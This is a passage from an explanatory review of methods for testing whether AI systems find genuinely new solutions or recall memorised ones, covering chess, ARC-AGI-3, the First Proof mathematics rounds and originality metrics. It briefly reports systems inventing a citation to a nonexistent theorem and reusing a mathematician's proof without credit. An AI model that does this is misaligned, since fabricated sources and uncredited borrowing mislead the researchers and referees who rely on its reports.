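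Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player, then calculated how much the move had worsened the player's position, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value). Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns and gave illegal moves that maximum.

| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal moves, %: common, near-common, artificial | Average loss: common, near-common, artificial |
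|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8, 82.4, 95.8 | 648, 893, 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4, 28.0, 67.6 | 175, 514, 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0, 21.0, 65.0 | 56, 441, 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0, 0, 12.4 | 9, 70, 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2, 8.2, 51.6 | 14, 207, 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 2.2, 17.0, 72.0 | 35, 434, 830 |

The figures for the GPT models come from a different move notation and a shallower Stockfish search than those for Gemini and Claude, so small differences between the families mean little. Claude's 72.0% rate of illegal moves also includes answers cut off by a length limit. This happened in 40% of the artificial positions, because Claude often began to explain its reasoning, against instructions. Without those answers, the rate was 54.3%.

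As a lower baseline, Pleiss and colleagues used a program that picks legal moves at random. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all had a higher average loss than this program, except for GPT-5 on common positions. The comparison favours the random program because it never incurs the penalty for an illegal move. But even when the researchers counted only legal moves, these three models did no better than random on artificial positions.

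The upper baseline was Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself. With two seconds per position, it had an average loss of 25 and made no illegal moves. This result shows that a system can play these positions well, though Leela is specialised for chess and searches ahead.

#### The effect of reasoning

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut its illegal moves on artificial positions from 65.0% to 12.4%. It also reduced the average loss in all three sets. Whether the model generalised better depends on how one measures it. Pleiss and colleagues define a generalisation ratio,

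R = average result on unfamiliar positions / average result on familiar positions,

where a value of 1 means that the model does equally well on both. If the result is a loss, poor generalisation pushes R above 1. If it is a score, poor generalisation pushes R below 1.

In the main results, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning lost an average of 298.8 centipawns on artificial positions and 11.7 on common ones, so R was about 25. With minimal reasoning, R was about 16. By this measure, reasoning made generalisation worse. But when R is calculated from the share of legal moves, it rose from 0.36 (35.0/97.0) to 0.88 (87.6/100), which is much closer to 1. Both calculations are correct. The ratio of losses grew because reasoning had almost eliminated the loss on common positions, which is the denominator. Evaluators should therefore report both averages alongside the ratio.

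Pleiss and colleagues also calculated the reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens, which was 22.5% on common positions and 3.8% on artificial ones. From this, they suggest that reasoning mainly helps the model use what it remembers. This inference is weak because the total reductions were much closer, at 77% and 65%. The figures per token differ mostly because GPT-5 wrote about 3,400 tokens for a common position and 17,000 for an artificial one, and a person would probably also think longer about a strange board.

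Their finding that progress is slowing has a similar problem. On artificial positions, the average loss fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but the second figure is for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Moderate reasoning reduced the loss by a further 65%.

Only GPT-5 was tested above the lowest reasoning setting, and none of the models dates from after February 2026. The results therefore don't show how Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash would play with more reasoning, or whether later models still make illegal moves in artificial positions.

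### When the altered problems are harder

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the altered problems may be harder. A student who scores 90% on one exam and 60% on a more difficult one hasn't necessarily memorised the first.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite-state machines that accept some strings of letters and reject others. They used 90 problems with published solutions and 180 new ones. They wrote 60 of the new problems by hand, combining conditions in unusual ways. For each of the other 120, they generated a random machine, derived a formula for the strings it accepts, and asked the models to build a machine from the formula.

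GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question about the basic theory correctly. On the design problems, all three scored lower on the new set than on the published one: GPT-5.1 fell from 84.2% to 20.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 85.0% to 29.3%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 89.5% to 59.1%. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on such tasks comes mainly from memorisation.

An example from Shelat and colleagues suggests that the size of the new problems could also explain why models fail on them. In the published problem, the machine must accept strings over a and b whose third-to-last letter is a. In the new one, the fourth-to-last letter must be a, and "bb" must never come before an a. Shelat and colleagues describe the reasoning for both as similar, and all three models solved the first problem and failed the second. But the smallest machine for the first problem has 8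 states, while the second needs 17, including a dead-end state for strings that can no longer qualify. The model therefore has to keep track of about twice as much. Many of the other new problems were also large, and the researchers rated 41% of them as hard.

When the researchers prompted Gemini to try four standard construction methods, its score on the new problems rose from 29.3% to 54.0%. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the original fall, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of problem size and the prompt.

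#### Kings in check

Pleiss and colleagues have a better answer to the objection. They accept that good moves may be harder to find on an artificial board, so they rely more on the illegal moves. They argue that the rules are identical in every position, so a player who knows them should become slower on a strange board but not break them more often. They cite an experiment in which novice and expert players detected checks with letters instead of the usual chess symbols. The players took longer, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

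However, the three sets don't test the same rules equally often. A player in check must get out of it, which makes most other moves illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the artificial positions, but in only 3.4% of the near-common ones and 0.4% of the common ones. In the artificial positions, 21.9% of the moves made by GPT-5 with moderate reasoning were illegal when it was in check, compared with about 1% when it wasn't. Nearly all its remaining illegal moves therefore came from being in check, which the common positions hardly tested.

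Even when the king was not in check, every model made more illegal moves on artificial boards than on near-common ones, so check doesn't explain the whole difference. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. The evidence that unfamiliar positions cause illegal moves is fairly good for models that use little reasoning, but much weaker for GPT-5 when it reasons.

Leela's results are another reason for caution about move quality. Its average loss ranged from 3.9 in its best set of positions to 53.7 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. That is close to the ratio of 16 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, even though Leela never trained on human games. Some of the increase is probably because mistakes do more damage in some positions. But Leela isn't a perfect control for difficulty, because random boards may also be unfamiliar to an engine that learned from its own games.

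#### Subtracting the control group's fall

Evaluators can account for differences in difficulty by giving both versions to a control group that can't have memorised the originals. Suppose the models' scores fall by 34 points, from 85% to 51%, and the control group's scores fall by 10. If the extra difficulty affects both groups equally, it explains 10 points of the models' fall and leaves 24 unexplained.

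The assumption of equal effects is questionable because the same ten-point drop can reflect a small or large increase in difficulty, depending on the starting accuracy. If the control group fell from 60% to 50%, its odds of a correct answer fell from 1.5 to 1, a factor of 1.5. Applying that factor to a model at 85% gives about 79%, so difficulty explains only 6 points of the model's 34-point drop, leaving 28 unexplained. If the group instead fell from 95% to 85%, its odds fell by a factor of about 3.4. That factor would take the model to about 63%, leaving only 12 points unexplained. An evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results, and preferably use a control group that does about as well as the models on the original problems.

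The remaining points may not all come from memorisation. The altered wording may be ambiguous, the text may break into unusual tokens, or certain operations may be harder for the models than for the control group. Memory can also contribute in two ways. In *MemoReason*, a model may lose the help of familiar facts, while in *The Riddle Riddle*, a remembered answer can mislead it. Adding a plain version of each lookalike, with the same logic but no resemblance to a riddle, would help separate these effects. If a model correctly answers that a visitor who arrives on Sunday and stays one night leaves on Monday, but gets the cowboy version wrong, the familiar form has misled it.

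The riddles are the strongest evidence against the difficulty objection, because people scored 30 points higher on the lookalikes. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the human scores are a reasonable measure of difficulty without recall. For the same reason, the scores don't show that people resist misleading memories better than models do. People who knew the riddles well might make the same mistakes, such as answering that the horse is called Sunday.

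Small changes to a problem can affect how well people do, even when the problem isn't based on a famous one. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and 46 open-weight models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing one word in a way that changed the correct answer could make a problem much easier or harder for both groups, and they often failed on similar items. An evaluator who had tested only the models might have taken the models' failures as a sign of memorised answers.

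Evaluators can also match the familiar and altered problems more closely before testing. For chess, Pleiss and colleagues propose using rare positions that could arise in a real game and have the same material and number of legal moves as the common ones. They also suggest giving the model a list of the legal moves, which would separate its ability to choose a good move from its ability to find a legal one.

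## Tasks whose solutions were not available at training time

An altered problem still resembles a published one, so a model may already have learned most of its solution. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing tasks whose solutions were unpublished when the model's training ended. They have used newly invented games, research questions whose answers mathematicians kept private, and models trained only on old text. All three keep the finished solution out of the training data, but the model may still have learned the method.

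### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built a set of small computer games for this purpose and describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by playing. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game responds, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

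The designers tried to make sure that no existing solution would work. They used no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and they avoided resemblances to existing video games. They also compared their own games with each other, and judged two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Finally, they had programs press keys at random, up to a million times, to check that nobody could complete the levels after the first by luck.

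Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps two private sets of 55, one for its competition and one for testing commercial models. It calls the set for commercial models "semi-private" because testing them means sending the games to the developers' servers. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, which limits how much a developer can gain by training on the public set.

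A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the model needed a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, the point where the foundation stops the run. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A model that completes only the first four levels, as efficiently as a person, therefore gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. If it needs twice as many actions, it gets 17%.

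When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model would get this score in five-level games by completing only the first level of each and taking about 3.7 times as many actions as a person.

### The harness and the score

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software that connects the model to the game), according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness treats all developers' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also retains the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

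| Model | Harness | Games | Score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9 |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on public games come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the oldest moves instead of dropping them, which nearly tripled the score.

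OpenAI has an obvious interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixed the two harnesses. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

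The higher score is no worse as evidence of novelty, because a harness that preserves reasoning gives the model only what it has already worked out in that game. Harnesses that contain people's strategies are a problem because the model may be following a method that someone else devised. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested these harnesses on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that hand-crafted strategies had helped on some games and not on others. But the Duke harness also let the model search its earlier moves with code, so better memory may explain part of the gain.

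The early scores may also have understated how well models could discover rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games to use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, needed an average of 29 steps per level on these versions, compared with 47 for people. The paper calls this a crude comparison because the new games only imitated the logic of the originals. The foundation denies that reading the grids was the limiting factor, because models could solve some games from the same grids with the right harness. Either way, a better ability to find new strategies can't explain the whole rise from 0.5% to 62.7%, some of which may come from reading grids more accurately and taking better notes.

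### Practice on similar puzzles

A developer who has never seen the private games can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, even though it kept the official test puzzles private. Each puzzle in those tests has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, which the solver infers from a few example pairs and applies to a new grid.

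*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get round this. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, few private ones would differ much from those the model had practised. Practice of this kind helps. The winners of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 used synthetic puzzles and further training during the test to reach 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

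The foundation's evidence about commercial models comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, Gemini wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those digits. This works like a cold-recall probe, because the model supplied information that was not in the prompt. Matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right only once in 90 tries on average.

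So Gemini had almost certainly trained on ARC material. But it could have learned the colours from the public puzzles alone, so the remark doesn't show that it had seen private puzzles or practised on millions of imitations. The foundation also made the broader claim that frontier models' training had covered this type of puzzle densely enough for them to need little adaptation, which remains a plausible inference.

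For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published fewer games and made the private games less like the published ones. It also says its official leaderboard will discount gains from direct preparation "to the extent possible", but outsiders can't see what a developer's training included.

Counting actions doesn't distinguish fast learning from long practice either. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This rules out blind trial and error, which was close to the approach of the best entries in a 2025 preview competition. The winner trained a network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58%. But long practice could also explain Astra's efficiency, since someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games would need fewer actions than a beginner.

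In its notes, Astra developed a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate test in which it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze-like game, added rules for combat and then for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened on screen. These records suggest that Astra worked out the rules of each game as it played. The search and planning programs it built from those rules are standard, so, as with Manufactoria, this is better evidence of a familiar method used in an unfamiliar setting than of a new method. ARC Prize also stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside a test.

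### Research questions with private answers

Mathematicians regularly prove results months before they publish them, which gives evaluators a supply of hard questions with known but private answers. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians started a project called *First Proof* by publishing ten such questions from their own work (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They kept the answers encrypted until 13 February.

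Martin Hairer, one of the eleven, says in The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he hasn't seen "any plausible example" of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept.

In the informal first round, anyone could try the questions for a week, and the organisers neither checked for human help nor graded the entries. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers' own trials with GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. OpenAI said that at least five, and later six, of its attempts with an unreleased model were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. Human experts had worked with OpenAI's model, so its proofs are weak evidence of what the model could find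 on its own.

#### The second round

The organisers tightened the procedure for a second round in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked other mathematicians for problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through a service that retained no data. They also wrote a statement about what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. These statements help to establish novelty because they record the experts' view of the literature before anyone has seen the models' answers.

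The contributors then tested the candidate problems on GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two candidates because the answers followed quickly from published results. No model solved any of the remaining ten problems. This was a useful check for closely related published work but a weak baseline, because the real test allowed 24 hours and included a stronger model, GPT-5.5 Pro.

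The organisers themselves ran four systems, which worked without human help. Thirty referees graded the anonymous solutions, with two or three assigned to each. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The table counts the solutions that the editors judged essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions.

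| System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro by itself | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault, and a fault also damaged Momus's run.

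#### Borrowed proofs

The solutions to the second problem show why a private answer doesn't guarantee a new method. Richard Schwartz had recently proved a 1977 conjecture that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop made by giving the strip a half-twist and joining its ends. For First Proof, he posed a related problem about maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that nobody could simply cite his theorem. He wrote in advance that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

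Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and even reused his labels for points, without citing him. Referees noted that a journal would probably have rejected a human author for this. Carrying the argument over to a different kind of map took some skill, but the central idea was Schwartz's. The only thing in ProofCouncil's solution that surprised the referees was how it built an example from six triangles in the second half.

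Referees suspected something similar in the first problem, where two solutions closely resembled published techniques without mentioning them. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that the systems did best on problems structurally similar to results in the literature.

The systems sometimes made up published results that their arguments needed. On a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, which no system solved, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the quoted statement was essentially the one the system was supposed to prove.

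#### Proofs that differed from the human ones

The best candidate for a new method came from a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation with a force that acts only where the solution is exactly zero. The question was whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical state. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't, and they warned that the force was too irregular for the classical methods.

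ProofCouncil used the published stochastic sewing lemma to show that the force has only a limited effect, then reached the conclusion by a classical argument. The human proof also relies on estimates from a sewing lemma but uses them differently, and ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless, and the editors described it as novel. The solution recombines two main ingredients that were already known, but the combination was not routine, since experts had taken a different approach.

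Another problem asked when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones reaches its average with at least a certain probability p. The human authors' main idea was a recombination that connected this question with a conjecture from the 1980s about sums of real numbers. No system made the connection. ProofCouncil derived a criterion that amounts to a case of the conjecture but didn't recognise it as one, so it missed a theorem that would have covered all very small values of p. It did prove the inequality for p = 2/k, where k is a whole number of at least 6, and this partial result appears to be new.

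On a problem in algebraic combinatorics, three systems gave correct formulas that differed from the human answer and from one another. Several parts of the proofs came from recent papers, in some cases without credit, so the different formulas don't show that the methods were new to mathematics.

*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026) reports comments from Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team and Lauren Williams, one of the organisers. Schmitt said that on some of the unsolved problems the system never found the one clever idea in the human proof, while on others it had the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Williams doubted that the unsolved problems were necessarily harder and thought their approaches were further from published work. The referees' reports fit her explanation, although ten problems are too few to test it properly.

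#### The third round

The most recent round, in October 2026, used ten new problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so a system would do better to submit nothing than a false proof. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and their models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct solutions for each.

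| System | Main model | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra by itself | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, including some whose human proofs were longer than the previous round had allowed. This is strong evidence of progress, though the problems and the marking had both changed. Siege declined to answer five of the problems. Astra's solutions cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for GPT-5.5 Pro in June.

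Referees judged the citations adequate in 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. That is an improvement on June, but readers must still find out for themselves which ideas came from earlier work. The three most successful systems also had web search, so they could have looked up methods during the test, though not the answers, which nobody had published.

The questions gave the entrants some help. "Prove that √3 is the infimum" includes the answer, and the entrants also knew that a proof existed and that it was short, whereas a researcher usually knows neither. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet test whether a system can come up with interesting conjectures or definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

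Each set of problems also works only once, because First Proof publishes everything after grading and a later model may have trained on the solutions. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, researchers tried their own system on the October problems. They kept it offline and removed the contributors' advance statements from the input, because those describe how the proofs work.

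### Models that know only the past

Evaluators can also train a model only on data from before a chosen past date, instead of waiting for new problems. Any discovery made after that date is then a possible test, and its full solution is available for comparison.

Talkie is a language model trained only on text written before 1931. Its developers compare it with a "modern twin", a similar model trained on recent text. If the twin can do a task and talkie can't, the difference probably comes from the training text, not the model's design. The comparison isn't perfect, because old text also differs from modern text in quality and range.

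In one test, talkie has to write a Python program after seeing a few examples in the prompt. Python appeared sixty years after talkie's cutoff, so talkie can't have memorised it, but it may need to change an example only slightly. If an example encodes a message by moving each letter three places forward in the alphabet, talkie can write a program to decode it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That requires some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but an evaluator should compare every successful program with the examples before calling it a new method.

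Talkie's answers also include some facts from after 1930, so its training text must have contained some later material. This is hard to avoid, because libraries sometimes misdate books, and old books often have newer introductions and footnotes. How much such a leak matters depends on the test. A later preface about the Second World War won't help a model write Python, but a single misdated textbook could supply the whole answer if the test is to rediscover a theory in physics.

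#### General relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is demanding but not impossible, because by 1911 much of the groundwork existed but the theory connecting it did not. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces and the calculus that the theory uses. Einstein had published his idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

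An evaluator could use a numerical prediction to tell the new theory from the old ideas. In 1911, Einstein calculated that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 seconds of arc. General relativity, the finished theory, gives about 1.75 because it also accounts for the curvature of space. A model that answers 0.83 may be repeating the 1911 paper, but one that derives 1.75 from its own equations has gone beyond it, provided that its training text included no reports of the 1919 eclipse observations that confirmed the larger value.

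The prompt can also reveal the theory. An evaluator who asks whether gravity could be a curvature of space and time has already supplied the central idea. A fairer prompt would describe only the problems that physicists knew about in 1911. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on old text may be too weak at mathematics even to follow the theory. Evaluators can check for this by giving the modern twin the same task. If it can't carry out the derivation even with the theory in its training text, talkie-sized models aren't yet a useful test of Hassabis's question.

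#### Solving the problem or matching the published method

General relativity is a single case, and a model might succeed or fail at it by luck. Historical backtesting uses many past results instead. The evaluator gives a model only the material available by a chosen date, asks for a prediction or a method, and compares the response with what researchers published later. If the model's training continued past that date, hiding the later papers from the prompt doesn't remove them from its memory, so the evaluator still needs a recall probe or a model with an earlier cutoff.

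The comparison with later work also needs care, because a problem can have more than one good solution. AInstein, a test built from published machine-learning research, therefore checks separately whether a model's proposal solves the problem and whether it matches the method in the paper. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, 20 of them with the published method. Those 20 solutions may be recalled or independently rediscovered, and the model's training cutoff can help show which. The other 40 can't be copies of the published solutions, but they may be standard alternatives that the papers' authors knew and didn't use. An evaluator who counted only matches would fail ProofCouncil's proof about the heat equation, which reached the right conclusion by a different method from the human authors'.

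## Checking a claimed new method against existing work

AInstein's evaluators could compare each proposal with a published method. When a model solves an open problem or reports an unknown enzyme, no such method exists, so evaluators have to look for earlier work that contains parts of the solution. Patent examiners call this a prior-art search.

The evaluator first breaks the strategy into ideas small enough to have appeared on their own, then searches for each one, including in other fields and under other names. The evaluator can then judge whether any of the ideas are new, whether only their combination is new, or whether both are familiar and only the result is new. For example, adding up the odd numbers below a limit that nobody has tried gives a new total, but the method is already known.

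### The ideas behind the unit-distance proof

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns a 1946 problem about how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and said it was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof, simplified it and compared its ideas with earlier work.

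Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65, and shrinking the grid by that factor puts them one unit away. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs of points one unit apart, but the total rises only slightly faster than n, the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for every positive ε the total stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for one fixed ε. In the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any positive value is enough to refute the conjecture.

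A grid point a steps across and b steps up corresponds to the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system made by adding roots of a polynomial to the fractions. The model used fields of higher degree, in which each number needs more than two coordinates.

| Idea in the proof | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Replace the grid with numbers from another field | Erdős's grid is the simplest case, and others had considered number fields |
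| Find many numbers of size 1 by sorting candidates into a limited number of classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh used a similar argument for another purpose |
| Use an infinite series of fields whose complexity stays under control | Golod and Shafarevich proved that such series exist, and others used them for codes and sphere packing |
| Make chosen primes factorise in every field of the series | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had proved a stronger version |
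| Keep the primes fixed and let the degree grow without limit | Mathematicians knew the approach in other areas, but apparently not for this problem |

Alon and colleagues call the growing degree a novel ingredient. One of them, Will Sawin, thinks people probably missed it because adding more points with any one fixed field just gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the group, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He thought of letting the degree grow but considered it a daunting approach that often fails. The idea had therefore occurred to at least one person, although it was missing from published work on the problem.

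Timothy Gowers suggests measuring how far a proof lies from existing knowledge by the hints that experts would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the experts then need time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because without the hints they could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. Ten bits of hints would save them from exploring about 1,000 directions. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is only one bit but unusually valuable because most experts believed the conjecture. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints is fairly short, and shorter than for the best human proof on a related problem. He calls this speculation, and says he would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

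Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished, and his own failed attempt is better evidence than an estimate made afterwards. Most of the ideas were old, but combining them was not routine for experts.

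Wood also points out that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a human author left out such citations, mathematicians would assume that the author had found the ideas independently, because authors are expected to cite what they used. They can't assume this about a model that has probably trained on the earlier papers. Victor Wang, another of the group, thinks the model's written reasoning indicates that it used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

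### Overlapping text in open training data

If a developer publishes the training data, evaluators can search it for each idea. The simplest search is for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n words. *GENIE* (2026), a paper discussed below, describes a common approach that scores a text's originality by the fraction of its n-grams that don't appear in the pretraining data. For example, a 100-word proof has 96 five-word sequences. If 72 of them appear in the data, the other 24 give the proof an originality score of 25%.

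A high score for new wording doesn't show that the method is new. One text may explain how to sum a series by adding "the first number to the last, the second to the second-last, and so on". Another may say to "fold the list in half so that each small term sits on a large one". They share no two-word sequence, but both describe the same method of pairing terms. Renaming variables or translating the text would also change the wording without changing the method.

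A low score doesn't show that the method is old either, because a new idea may take up only a few lines of a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that a proof OpenAI released in August 2026 explains the standard set-up at length, then introduces what he considers the crucial step deep in the paper, without comment. An overlap score would average that step with pages of familiar text.

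Searching by meaning, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for test items, catches reworded versions of the same problem. But an evaluator has to look for the same idea in problems that may have nothing else in common. Someone who searched only for texts about unit distances would have missed Ellenberg and Venkatesh's argument, which had nothing to do with distances between points.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) define a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data. They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched an answer from after the model's knowledge cutoff.

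They also varied the share of training statements that appeared exactly once, which they call the monofact rate. If 200 of 1,000 statements appear once, the rate is 20%. A standard statistical estimate then gives about a 20% chance that the next statement from the same source is one the model hasn't seen. Models trained on data with higher monofact rates made more discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also proved that a model that makes discoveries must make some false claims. If each plausible candidate has probability p of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false claims is p/(1 − p). With p = 0.1, that is one discovery for every nine false claims, so evaluators need to know about a model's failures as well as its successes. But the definition covers new statements, not new methods, and a model can reach an unseen formula by a procedure it practised on thousands of other formulas.

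### Comparing features instead of words

*GENIE* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin and New York University, compares the features of responses instead of their wording. The researchers applied it to long stories written by language models. They asked GPT-4.1 ten times to list the features of creative writing, grouped the replies and settled on six: agent, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.

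For each of 50 writing prompts, another model wrote questions such as "Where does the story take place?" and assigned each question to one feature. The researchers compared the answers for a new story with those for reference stories written from the same prompt. The novelty score for a question is the average dissimilarity between the new story's answer and each reference answer. If a story's setting is completely different from the settings of three reference stories and identical to that of a fourth, its score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The score for a feature is the average over its questions, and the researchers report each feature separately instead of combining them into a total.

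In tests, the measure detected edits to one feature of a story at a time but showed no significant change when the story was only paraphrased. An n-gram measure wrongly counts a paraphrase as different. The language model that judged the dissimilarities agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

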